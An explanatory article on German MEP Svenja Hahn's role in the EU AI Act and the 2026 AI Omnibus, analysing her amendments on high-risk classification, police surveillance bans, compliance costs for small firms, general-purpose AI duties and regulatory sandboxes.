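# Svenja Hahn on risk-based AI regulation, small firms and innovation in the EU AI Act

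## Hahn's role and how the AI Act sorts systems by risk

Svenja Hahn is a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the European Union's AI Act. She belongs to the Free Democratic Party (FDP), Germany's liberal and business-friendly party, and sits with Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal group. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers nearly every sector of the economy and bases a firm's duties on how much harm a particular use of AI could do. Hahn wants the law to ban uses of AI that threaten civil rights, put requirements on risky ones and leave the rest alone, and she worries most about the burden on small firms. She took the same position in the 2026 talks on the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act.

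### Hahn's offices and what they let her decide

Hahn has sat in the Parliament since 2019. According to *Svenja Hahn MEP*, a profile by IPAC, an international network of legislators, she was one of the lead negotiators for the AI Act and coordinated her group's work on the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Since 2024 she has also been a coordinator in the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection. The special committee wrote a report but no law, and Hahn noted in eco's *The Parliamentary View* (2022), an interview with the association of the German internet industry, that the AI Act lay outside the committee's remit. The ALDE Party (2024), which brings together liberal parties from across Europe, elected her president on 6 October 2024 and re-elected her in July 2026, though the office carries no vote on legislation.

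Hahn was Renew's shadow rapporteur on both laws in the internal market committee. A rapporteur drafts the Parliament's position on a bill and leads its side of the talks, while the other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. The internal market and civil liberties committees shared the AI files, so each law had two rapporteurs. Renew's Dragoș Tudorache was the civil liberties rapporteur on the first law, according to Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2023), and Renew's Michael McNamara held the post on the second. McNamara's counterpart in Hahn's committee was Arba Kokalari of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026).

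A shadow rapporteur can table amendments and trade them for compromise wording. Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act* reported that the rapporteurs' first draft on the Omnibus included only the points on which the two agreed. Several shadows then published their own amendments. Shadows also meet the rapporteurs before a trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a text.

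A shadow rapporteur cannot adopt a compromise alone. It needs a majority in committee and another in the full Parliament, and then the Council, where the national governments sit, must accept the same text. In April 2026 the Council's presidency found no support among governments for the Parliament's plan to move a whole list of product laws into a lighter regime (Council of the EU, *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI*, 2026). The eventual deal moved only machinery. Hahn said afterwards that she had wanted the same for more sectors (Rolland-Calligaro, *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to “nudifiers”*, 2026).

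Readers therefore cannot reliably infer Hahn's views from the final texts, or her influence from her group's press releases. In a May 2023 release, she found "a clear liberal handwriting" in the Parliament's position on the AI Act, but Tudorache said in the same release that all the major groups supported it.

### Main dates, 2021 to 2026

- **April 2021:** The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposes the AI Act.
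- **April 2022:** Hahn sets out her general argument in the eco interview.
- **May and June 2023:** The two lead committees and then the full Parliament adopt a negotiating position.
- **December 2023:** Parliament and Council reach a deal.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, after its adoption that spring.
- **February 2025:** The first bans start to apply. Duties for general-purpose AI models follow in August.
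- **19 November 2025:** The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus, as the law firm White & Case recounts in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).
- **7 May 2026:** Negotiators agree on the Omnibus. The lead committees approve the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, by the count in Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).
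- **June 2026:** The Parliament adopts the Omnibus on the 16th and the Council on the 29th. It enters into force on 27 July.

### Four levels of risk

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and it ties that risk largely to a system's "intended purpose". The consolidated text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act regulates face-matching software lightly when it unlocks a phone, but imposes heavy duties on similar software that helps police pick a suspect out of recorded footage.

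The highest risk tier in the European Commission's *AI Act* consists of nine prohibited practices. They include social scoring, scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build face databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. The police ban has exceptions, such as searches for missing persons. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, added by the Omnibus, applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

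The next category is high-risk systems, which firms may sell only if the systems meet a set of requirements. Systems in the category below that have only disclosure requirements, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at an AI-generated picture.

The Act barely affects the large group of remaining systems, for which spam filters and video games are the usual examples. The Council of the EU, in *Artificial intelligence*, describes these as untouched by the Act, but under one article, every provider and deployer of AI should support its staff's understanding of the technology. The Omnibus softened that article by dropping any guaranteed level of knowledge.

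Kai Zenner, who advises the German EPP member Axel Voss, estimates in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* that under 1 percent of AI systems are banned and between 5 and 15 percent are high-risk. He gives no source for these figures, and the high-risk range is wide enough to matter, since its upper end is three times the lower. General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, have no single purpose and fit badly into a scheme based on uses, so the Act gives their providers separate duties.

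### Two routes into the high-risk class

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, courts and elections. It includes software that sorts CVs or scores exams.

A place on the list does not settle the matter. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system escapes the class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can rely on this where the system does one of four things:

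- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review;
- it only prepares the ground for an assessment.

A provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt from the high-risk class, but it must document its reasoning before sale and register the system. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Hahn tabled amendments on which systems should count as high-risk.

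The other route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on particular products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component, so one that only assists the user, tunes performance or adds convenience no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

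How much of the AI Act applies to a product depends on which of Annex I's two sections covers it. Section A includes medical devices, toys and lifts. AI in these products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, alongside the product law. The manufacturer checks both sets of rules through the product law's own procedure. Where the two sets overlap, Hahn calls it "double regulation".

Section B mainly covers transport, including cars, tractors, aircraft, marine equipment and railways. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply there, so a carmaker looks to vehicle law for its AI rules. Most of those articles amend the transport laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under them.

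The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risk, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that this in principle spares manufacturers a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Act's provisions on classification and on testing in real-world conditions still apply to Section B products, so Renew overstated the change when it announced that machinery was outside the Act altogether.

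### What a high-risk provider must do

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Zenner illustrates the chain with the software company SAP, which might build a recruitment tool on another firm's general-purpose model and sell it to the city of Hamburg. SAP is then the provider. Hamburg is the deployer, with a shorter list of duties about how it uses the tool. SAP would have to:

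1. Set up a risk management process that identifies foreseeable harms, reduces them, and continues for as long as the system is in use.
2. Train, validate and test the system on data that meet quality criteria, and look for bias in them.
3. Write technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance, and build in automatic logs.
4. Give the deployer instructions that explain the system's purpose and its limits.
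5. Design the system so that a person can oversee it and step in, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure.
6. Run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and responsibility inside the firm.
7. Carry out a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the requirements. For a recruitment tool the provider does this itself; some other systems need an outside body. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written for the purpose, benefits from a presumption that it complies.
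8. Sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and enter the system in an EU database.
9. Monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents to the authorities, and repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

The duties do not apply yet. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products. In the recitals to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators explained that they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Firms have spent money on preparation, but the full regime is not yet in operation, so claims about its effect on innovation, including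 Hahn's, are still forecasts.

### Hahn's general argument

Hahn summarised her case in the eco interview of 13 April 2022, a year after the Commission's proposal and about seven months before ChatGPT appeared. She said AI was already part of everyday life, in music recommendations and vaccine development. She considered overregulation of harmless applications "the biggest killer of innovation".

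Hahn wanted a narrow framework law that dealt with what is specific to artificial intelligence, because politicians from several camps kept trying to regulate matters that other laws already covered. She also wanted it to keep bureaucracy small, especially for startups and for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff. In the same interview, she supported regulation to stop applications that endanger human rights and democracy, and wanted the EU to help set technical standards so that authoritarian states would not set them alone.

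She accused conservatives of spreading "surveillance fantasies", meaning biometric monitoring in public spaces, and the political left of repeatedly trying to regulate AI applications down to the smallest detail. She made the same two criticisms in May 2023, when the Parliament's committees backed a ban on biometric surveillance in public.

Describing Hahn as a liberal between two opposing sides fits the debate on policing, where she wanted a stricter law than the conservatives did, but it fits the debate on industry less well. In April 2026, she and Voss, a Christian Democrat, argued for the lighter treatment of product laws in *Simplifying AI without reducing protection* (Hahn and Voss, 2026).

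Hahn gave eco no figures for her claim about innovation. One difficulty with the claim is that the Act places almost no duties on harmless applications, so the maker of a music recommender has little to fear from it. Her complaint has merit if the high-risk class includes systems that do no serious harm, or if firms are so unsure of the boundary that they act as though it does. Zenner raised a concern similar to the second, warning that companies would lack confidence and buy expensive outside audits even where the law lets them assess themselves.

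In 2026, the legislators conceded in the Omnibus recitals that the old definition of a safety component could extend the high-risk label further than the risk justified. That concession concerns products, so it does not support Hahn's case on Annex III. There, a defender of detailed rules can reply that a tool used to reject job applicants or refuse loans was never harmless.

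## Which systems should count as high-risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal automatically classed every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. A firm selling recruitment software would have had to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, even if the software played only a small part in the hiring decision. Hahn's amendments of June 2022 would have classed a listed system as high-risk only if the provider's own assessment showed that serious harm was likely.

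### Hahn's test of likely harm

The amendments appear in Parltrack's *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, which compiles all those she signed on the file. The two lead committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*.

Hahn retitled Annex III a list of "critical areas". A provider whose system had an intended purpose in one of those areas would then have to:

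1. Name every possible harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, whether to individuals, organisations or society at large.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm was.
3. Set out the system's potential benefits.
4. List the measures available or already taken against the likelier harms.
5. Assess whether the damage could be undone, and how far the system made decisions without human influence.
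6. Meet the high-risk requirements if significant harm was likely, "in a way that is appropriate and proportionate" to the risks found.

Two new definitions supported the test. Amendment 939 defined risk by probability and severity, and Amendment 940 defined "significant harm" as material harm of exceptional severity. Harm counted as exceptionally severe in particular if it was hard to reverse, if it materially damaged someone's health or safety, or if the affected person depended on the outcome.

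The word "exceptional" in the second definition suggests a very small class, but most people who apply for a job, a loan or a public benefit depend on the outcome in some sense. Two providers of similar tools could therefore apply the definition in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

Under the fourth step, a provider that had already fixed a problem could argue that harm was no longer likely and so leave the high-risk class. This would reward firms for making systems safer, but it would also free them from the duties that let others verify the fix, such as logging, technical documentation and monitoring after sale.

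Tudorache, the lead negotiator for Hahn's group, did not join her in proposing the test. Parltrack's list for him includes the definition of significant harm but neither the definition of risk nor the test, while its list for Nicola Beer, a fellow FDP member, includes all three. Tudorache tabled a much narrower exemption, amendment 1435, which covered a listed system only if it used no personal or biometric data, played no part in decisions affecting people and was not a safety component of a product.

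### Changes to the list of uses

Hahn also rewrote individual entries in Annex III. The Commission had covered AI used for recruitment in general, while her version covered systems that make hiring decisions autonomously or "materially influence" them. She used the same wording for promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers. Sandro Gozi, another Renew member, signed the matching recital, amendment 563, according to Parltrack's *193 Amendments of Sandro GOZI related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

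The Commission had already exempted credit-scoring systems that "small-scale providers" built for their own use. These providers were micro and small enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 50 staff. Hahn and Gozi extended the exemption to all SMEs and startups, and so to lenders with up to 249 staff. They kept the Commission's justification that the impact was very limited in scale and that customers had alternatives on the market.

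The credit exemption is the weakest of her changes by her own principles. She otherwise judges systems by what they might do to a person, but this exemption depends on how many people the lender employs. A borrower wrongly refused by a medium-sized lender is no better off than one refused by a large bank. A smaller lender's faulty model can affect fewer borrowers, which is a reason for lighter duties but hardly for removing them altogether.

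Other amendments lengthened the list or made the rules stricter. One, recorded by Parltrack, added systems that draw conclusions from a person's tone of voice, body language or other biometric data, where the result had legal effects or affected the person's rights. Hahn wanted an outside body to check such systems before sale. She also extended the entries on policing and migration to firms working on an authority's behalf, so that a police force could not avoid the rules by hiring a contractor. She wanted public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and to enter its use in a public database.

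### From her amendments to Article 6(3)

The final Act contains Hahn's definition of risk almost word for word. This is weak evidence of her influence, because EU law on medical devices already defined risk in nearly the same way. The Act leaves out her definition of significant harm and any exemption for small lenders. Its high-risk entry on credit exempts only systems that detect financial fraud.

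The idea of filtering listed systems before classing them as high-risk did survive, though other negotiators had arrived at it too. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) presents the institutions' negotiating texts side by side. In December 2022, the Council proposed excluding systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023, the Parliament proposed that a listed system should count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify a national authority, which would then have three months to object.

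Negotiators settled on Article 6(3), which lists four kinds of minor task. Its wording is close to Hahn's where it allows an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". But the Act treats a listed system as high-risk until the provider can show that an exemption applies, whereas Hahn treated it as ordinary until an assessment showed likely harm. Her rule would therefore have favoured the provider in doubtful cases, where the Act favours the person affected.

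Unlike the Act, Hahn's test had no rule against exempting systems that profile people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, reliability or finances.

Hahn had more success with the procedure for changing the list. The Commission had asked only for power to add uses. She, Beer and Tudorache proposed letting it remove uses as well, and the final Act allows this under conditions. She and Beer also wanted the Commission to weigh a system's benefits and its degree of autonomy before adding it, and the Act names both as criteria.

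### Two recruitment tools compared

Suppose one firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants by how well they are likely to perform, and another a tool that only converts CVs into a common layout. The four texts treat the two tools as follows.

| Text | Ranks applicants | Only reformats CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | High-risk, because employers use it for recruitment | Probably high-risk if sold for recruitment, with no exemption available |
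| Hahn's amendments, 2022 | High-risk only if the provider finds significant harm likely | Not high-risk, because it does not influence the decision |
| Tudorache's amendment, 2022 | High-risk | High-risk if the list covers it, because CVs contain personal data |
| Final Act | Always high-risk, because it profiles applicants | Exempt as a narrow procedural task, if the provider documents and registers it |

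The reformatting tool supports Hahn's complaint about the original proposal. The tool does little harm, and the burden of requiring risk management, bias checks and a conformity assessment for it outweighs the protection they provide. The Act addresses this by exempting narrow procedural tasks, and its recitals give the conversion of unstructured data into structured data as an example. The tool would lose the exemption if the firm added a suitability score to the new layout.

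The ranking tool shows a problem with Hahn's definition, which was open to two readings and let the provider choose between them. The provider could reason that a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, so the harm is reversible and therefore not exceptional. That is arguable for one applicant and one vacancy. It is much less convincing if many employers buy the same tool, because a bias in it would then hurt the applicant's chances with all of them.

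### How many systems are high-risk

Hahn's case for a filter depends partly on how many systems the original list would have covered. The usual estimate of 5 to 15 percent, which Zenner repeats, comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The Commission used it as a working assumption to calculate costs and had not counted systems on the market.

Industry figures are higher. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, surveyed 113 startups with partner organisations in 2022 and reported a high-risk share of 33 to 50 percent. The association had an interest in reporting a high share, and the firms were judging themselves against a law still under negotiation. Startups are also a poor sample of all AI, since many sell to sectors on the high-risk list, such as health and recruitment. The survey may accurately reflect its members' worries, but it is weak evidence about the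 whole market.

A 2023 study by appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, is more informative because it classified actual systems. Of 106 AI systems used in business functions such as human resources, finance and customer service, it rated 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40 percent. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample was therefore between 18 and 58 percent. The systems were not chosen at random, so this range cannot be generalised to the economy as a whole.

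The 40 percent figure is the most useful of these for Hahn's argument. If specialists with time to study the text could not classify two in five systems, a startup without a lawyer would do no better, and some firms would presumably comply out of caution. This supports her complaint that the boundary is uncertain more than her claim that the high-risk class was too wide.

Hahn's own test probably would not have helped. The Commission's text required a provider to decide whether its product was on the list. Hahn's would also have required it to judge whether harm was likely, whether it was exceptional and whether "society at large" might suffer it. Fewer systems would probably have counted as high-risk, but every provider in a listed area would have had to assess its system to find out, including the small firms she wanted to spare. Article 6(3) has a milder form of the same problem, since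 someone must still decide what counts as "narrow" or "preparatory".

Both studies came before the final exemption, so neither measures the class as it stands.

### Providers judging their own exemption

A provider that classifies its own system has an obvious reason to decide that it is not high-risk, since that is cheaper. More than a hundred civil society organisations made this objection in September 2023, when they urged the negotiators to drop the filter and return to automatic classification. They worried that a firm could exempt itself without the people affected by its product finding out.

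The objection is stronger against Hahn's version than against the law. Neither the amendment containing her test nor the one changing Article 6 required a provider to publish a negative assessment or send it to an authority. The public database she proposed for state bodies covered only high-risk systems, so it would not have included a system that its provider had judged not to be high-risk. According to the text on Parltrack, she also wanted to limit fines for breaching most of the Act's requirements to cases of gross negligence, so a provider that misjudged its system through ordinary carelessness would not have been fined.

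Supporters of self-assessment can point out that providers already check most high-risk Annex III systems themselves. Requiring an authority to approve each exemption would also create a queue, and a small firm may run out of money while it waits. The Act is meant to address both concerns by letting the provider decide, subject to later checks. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can re-examine an exempted system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

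Such checks only work if the authorities know which systems to examine, which is why registration became contentious in the AI Omnibus. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to abolish the duty to register exempted systems in the EU database. Providers would still have had to document why they considered a system exempt and provide that documentation on request. The Commission argued that it was disproportionate to require the same paperwork for these systems as for high-risk ones.

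The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy authorities, opposed the change in January 2026. They warned that it would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim undeserved exemptions. The duty remained in the law.

Keeping the registration requirement seems better, even on Hahn's premises. Filling in a database entry costs far less than a conformity assessment, and without the entry an authority would learn of an exempted system only by chance or from a complaint. A public record also makes a generous exemption easier to defend. However, registration does not show that the provider's reasoning is sound, and an understaffed authority may never read the entry.

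### Bans on police surveillance

Hahn wanted no filter and no case-by-case assessment for policing. The Commission had proposed to ban police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, which in practice mostly means facial recognition. Police could still use it to look for crime victims and missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in crimes carrying a maximum sentence of at least three years.

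Hahn's amendments deleted all three exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification, along with their rules on judicial authorisation. Beer and Tudorache signed the main amendment, 1234. She kept identification from recorded footage in the high-risk class, so the ban covered only the live scanning of crowds, which the Commission said in its recital could make people feel under constant surveillance and discourage them from assembling.

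The same three members proposed banning predictive policing, which the Commission had classed as high-risk. Amendment 1223 covered systems that estimate whether a person will offend or reoffend, or that predict crimes from profiling, personality traits or the past behaviour of individuals or groups. In a recital that Gozi also signed, Hahn called such systems a violation of human dignity and the presumption of innocence.

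Hahn and Beer, without Tudorache, went further and proposed banning AI that monitors private messages, including any measure that would undermine end-to-end encryption. About a month earlier, the Commission had proposed a law on detecting child abuse material in online messages. The ban was worded so broadly that it could arguably have covered AI spam filters, which also scan private content in bulk.

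Hahn therefore asked for proof of likely harm before the law burdened a company, but was ready to ban police tools outright. This difference can be defended. Police can detain people, and nobody can opt out of a camera in a public square, so the practice itself damages freedom, however well a vendor built the system. The defence is weaker for hiring software, because someone who needs work cannot easily opt out of an employer's screening either, and there her amendments relied on the vendor's judgment.

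The Parliament adopted a full ban on live identification in June 2023, but negotiators dropped it in the trilogue. The final Act again allows police to use live identification to search for certain victims and missing persons, respond to threats to life and locate suspects in listed serious crimes. They need authorisation and a national law permitting it. The Act also keeps a narrower ban on predictive policing, which covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on facts linked to a crime.

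Table.Media reported in January 2024 that Hahn led the FDP's opposition to the agreement on biometric recognition in public spaces. She called it "unspeakable" that Spain, which had negotiated for the Council, had ensured that the written text departed from the trilogue deal on crucial points.

The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 80 Renew members voted for it, two voted against and seven abstained. These totals don't show how Hahn voted, and her statement that day is consistent with either support or abstention. In Renew Europe's release on the vote, she listed the risk classification among "important successes" for European innovation, but added that she had wanted an even more innovation-friendly law.

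## Compliance costs, general-purpose AI and sandboxes for small firms

Much of the compliance work for a high-risk system costs about the same whether the provider has forty customers or four thousand. Hahn's case for helping small firms depends on how large that cost is and whether her remedies reduce it.

Suppose two firms each spend €200,000 on documentation, testing, legal advice and written procedures before they can sell a recruitment tool. The small firm has 40 customers who each pay €25,000 a year, so the cost equals 20 percent of its annual revenue, or €5,000 per customer. The large firm has 4,000 customers paying the same price, so its cost is 0.2 percent of revenue, or €50 per customer. To recover the money within a year, the small firm would have to raise its price by 20 percent.

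A startup with no revenue is worse off, because it has to pay before its first sale. The example slightly exaggerates the gap, since a large provider usually has more versions to test and more customers to monitor.

Business owners raised this worry with Hahn directly in February 2024, when she spoke at a chamber of commerce event near Rottweil in southern Germany. According to the chamber's press release, NRWZ's *Zentrales Zukunftsthema KI* (2024), the firms there worried most about bureaucratic costs and losing ground to foreign competitors. In that account, none of them estimated the costs.

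### What one high-risk system costs

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, which it assumed cost €170,000 to develop. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, so a provider would pay at most €14,500, or under 9 percent of the development cost. The customer would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

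The Commission had paid for a supporting study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, which produced a higher estimate than the Commission's own. The researchers multiplied the estimated hours for each task by a wage and arrived at €29,277 per system, about 17 percent of the development cost. The largest items were accuracy and robustness (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764). The total applies to a firm that does none of this work already. The Commission's figure is lower because the Commission counted oversight as the customer's cost and deducted work that firms would do without a law.

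Both totals leave out the most expensive item, the quality management system. The study estimated its cost separately, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. A firm needs only one system, however many products it sells, which again favours large firms.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, warned that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit. The €400,000 is almost exactly the CEPS study's highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance. CEPS researchers replied that their high figures described firms with nothing in place, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk.

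Later contributions added little new measurement of compliance costs. In a written answer of January 2025 (European Commission, *Parliamentary question*, 2025), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen argued that the burden was limited because few systems are high-risk and many of those need only a self-assessment, but she gave no amount in euros. In *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), ACT, a trade association for app developers, put the cost of one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. It attributed the figure to Commission impact assessments, not to its members' accounts. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding.

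The low and high figures differ more than tenfold mainly because they include different costs. A maker of medical devices can add AI to the certified quality system it already runs, so its cost should be nearer the low end. A five-person startup selling its first recruitment tool has no such system, so its cost could be nearer the high end. Hahn's concern therefore applies most to new firms in sectors that had no product regulation before the AI Act.

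### Relief for small firms

In March 2022 Hahn tabled several amendments for small firms in the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI), which gave an opinion on the Act. She tabled most of them again in the lead committees that June. Parltrack's comparison of her amendments with the original wording shows that many widened relief the Commission had already proposed.

The Commission wanted to give "small-scale providers" (those with fewer than 50 staff) priority access to sandboxes, a dedicated channel for advice, and conformity assessment fees scaled to the size of the firm. In amendments 774, 776 and 778, Hahn extended these measures to all SMEs and startups. Her amendment 777 added a requirement that member states help SMEs take part in standard-setting.

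Help with standard-setting may be important for small firms. AI systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act, so the people who write the standards largely decide what compliance involves. Large companies can send engineers to committee meetings for years, but startups rarely can, and they may end up with procedures designed for firms with compliance departments.

Lower fees help fewer firms, because most providers of Annex III systems do their own checks and pay no outside body. The discount also does not reduce the provider's own work or legal bills.

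The final Act includes all four measures in Article 62. In amendments 802 and 805, Hahn also wanted to add burden reduction for SMEs and startups to the law's stated subjects. Article 1 only partly reflects this, as it mentions support for innovation with a focus on SMEs but not reducing burdens.

The Omnibus then extended some of the relief to small mid-caps, which ACT describes as companies with under 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. The legislators explained in the recitals, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, that a growing firm should not suddenly face the rules for large enterprises when it outgrows the SME definition. The Commission, Parliament and Council supported the extension, according to a legal alert on the trilogue deal, so the extension is poor evidence of Hahn's personal influence.

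| Measure | Hahn's 2022 amendments | Final Act, 2024 | After the Omnibus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower conformity fees | SMEs and startups | SMEs | No change |
| Priority in sandboxes | SMEs and startups | SMEs | Small mid-caps too, but only in the EU-level sandbox |
| Advice channel | SMEs, startups and other innovators | SMEs and other innovators | No change, though authorities may also advise small mid-caps |
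| Help with standard-setting | SMEs | SMEs | No change |
| Technical documentation | Equivalent documents, if the authority approves | Simplified form for SMEs | Same form for small mid-caps |
| Quality management system | Fewer required elements for every provider | Simplified version for firms with under 10 staff | Simplified version for all SMEs |
| Maximum fines | Lower percentage for SMEs that breach a ban | The lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover for SMEs | Same rule for small mid-caps, except for breaches of a ban |

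ACT tells its members that small mid-caps now have priority access to sandboxes. This is true only for the EU-level sandbox, because the legislators did not change Article 62.

Simplifying the quality management system could save small firms the most, since the 2021 study found that this system was the largest cost. The savings depend on guidelines the Commission has yet to write, and the simpler version must not lower the level of protection. SMEs with "partner" or "linked" enterprises cannot use it, so a startup could lose access by selling a quarter of its shares to a large industrial company. EU law makes exceptions for some investors, such as venture capital funds.

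The final Act is more lenient on fines for small firms than Hahn's own text. She proposed a maximum of €20 million or 3 percent of turnover, "whichever is higher", for an SME that breached a ban. Read literally, this would have exposed a firm with a turnover of €10 million to a fine of up to €20 million. The Act sets the maximum at €35 million or 7 percent but applies the lower figure to SMEs, so the same firm risks at most €700,000.

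### General-purpose AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for AI without a specific purpose. Hahn's amendment 498, from March 2022, would have left such systems outside the Act until someone adapted them to a regulated use. Whoever adapted a system would become its provider and take on all the duties. The original developer would have to give that firm the information it needed to comply, but not its trade secrets, and would be responsible only for that information's accuracy.

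This suited large developers better than their small customers. A startup that turned a language model into a recruitment tool would have been responsible for training data it had never seen and a model it could not inspect.

In June 2022 Hahn moved some responsibility back to the developer. Under amendments 404 and 1129, the developer also had to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. However, her amendments were not fully consistent. Amendment 1977, from the same day, excluded suppliers of "general purpose application programming interfaces" from the definition of a provider, and many businesses access models through such interfaces.

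ChatGPT had been on the market for a year by the final negotiations in December 2023. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for the underlying models instead of binding rules, but the deal put legal duties on the models' developers. All developers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document the model and inform the firms that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Fritz-Ulli Pieper, a technology lawyer quoted in Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023), described the rules on generative models as "more limited and graded than initially".

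Hahn welcomed this part of the deal. In the Renew Europe release of 8 December 2023, she said that small and medium-sized companies building on systems such as ChatGPT "won't be hassled by unnecessary regulatory burdens". She added that the deal gave European AI companies the space to compete at the top level.

Hahn still wanted to spare small firms, but she changed her view of what duties the original developer should have. She did not explain the change in either set of amendments. ChatGPT cannot explain all of it, because her June 2022 amendments came five months before its release. It is more likely that she came to see the weakness of a rule that gave the customer all the duties but only some of the information. The arrival of a few dominant models then made the problem more urgent.

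Her claim about SMEs is true of most products but not of high-risk ones. A startup that adds a chatbot to its travel website gets documentation from the model's developer and has few duties of its own. Most firms that fine-tune a model also avoid a provider's duties, because under Commission guidelines of July 2025 they normally count as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power of the original training. But a startup that builds a recruitment tool on the same model must still meet all the high-risk duties.

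Her two aims can conflict. Lighter duties give a European model developer more freedom, but they may leave the small firms that depend on its model with less information. ACT, a lobby for small developers, sees the general-purpose rules as a burden and complains that the Omnibus gave no relief from them to members "building on or with foundation models".

The Omnibus strengthened the position of firms that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A provider that refuses can be fined. A provider can avoid the duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious providers have good reason to do so.

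### A startup in a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a system under a regulator's guidance before selling it. For example, a startup that has built software to rank job applicants could use a sandbox if it does not know whether its bias tests are good enough.

A firm that wants to join a regulatory sandbox first applies to the national authority, which has three months to decide. Under *Article 58* of the AI Act, the European Commission sets common rules on eligibility, selection and the terms of participation. Access is free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs.

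The startup and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan that covers what the firm will test, how and for how long. If the firm wants to try the tool on real applicants, the plan must cover that too. Before the Omnibus, the firm might have needed a separate testing plan for this.

During the tests, the authority gives guidance and watches for risks. The data protection authority also takes part because the software processes personal data. If the tool unfairly rejects older applicants, the startup has to correct it. The authority can suspend the tests or end them permanently if no effective fix exists, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains.

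The sandbox ends with an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The startup can use the report as evidence in its conformity assessment, and authorities must take it into account favourably. The report is not a certificate, so the startup still has to complete the assessment.

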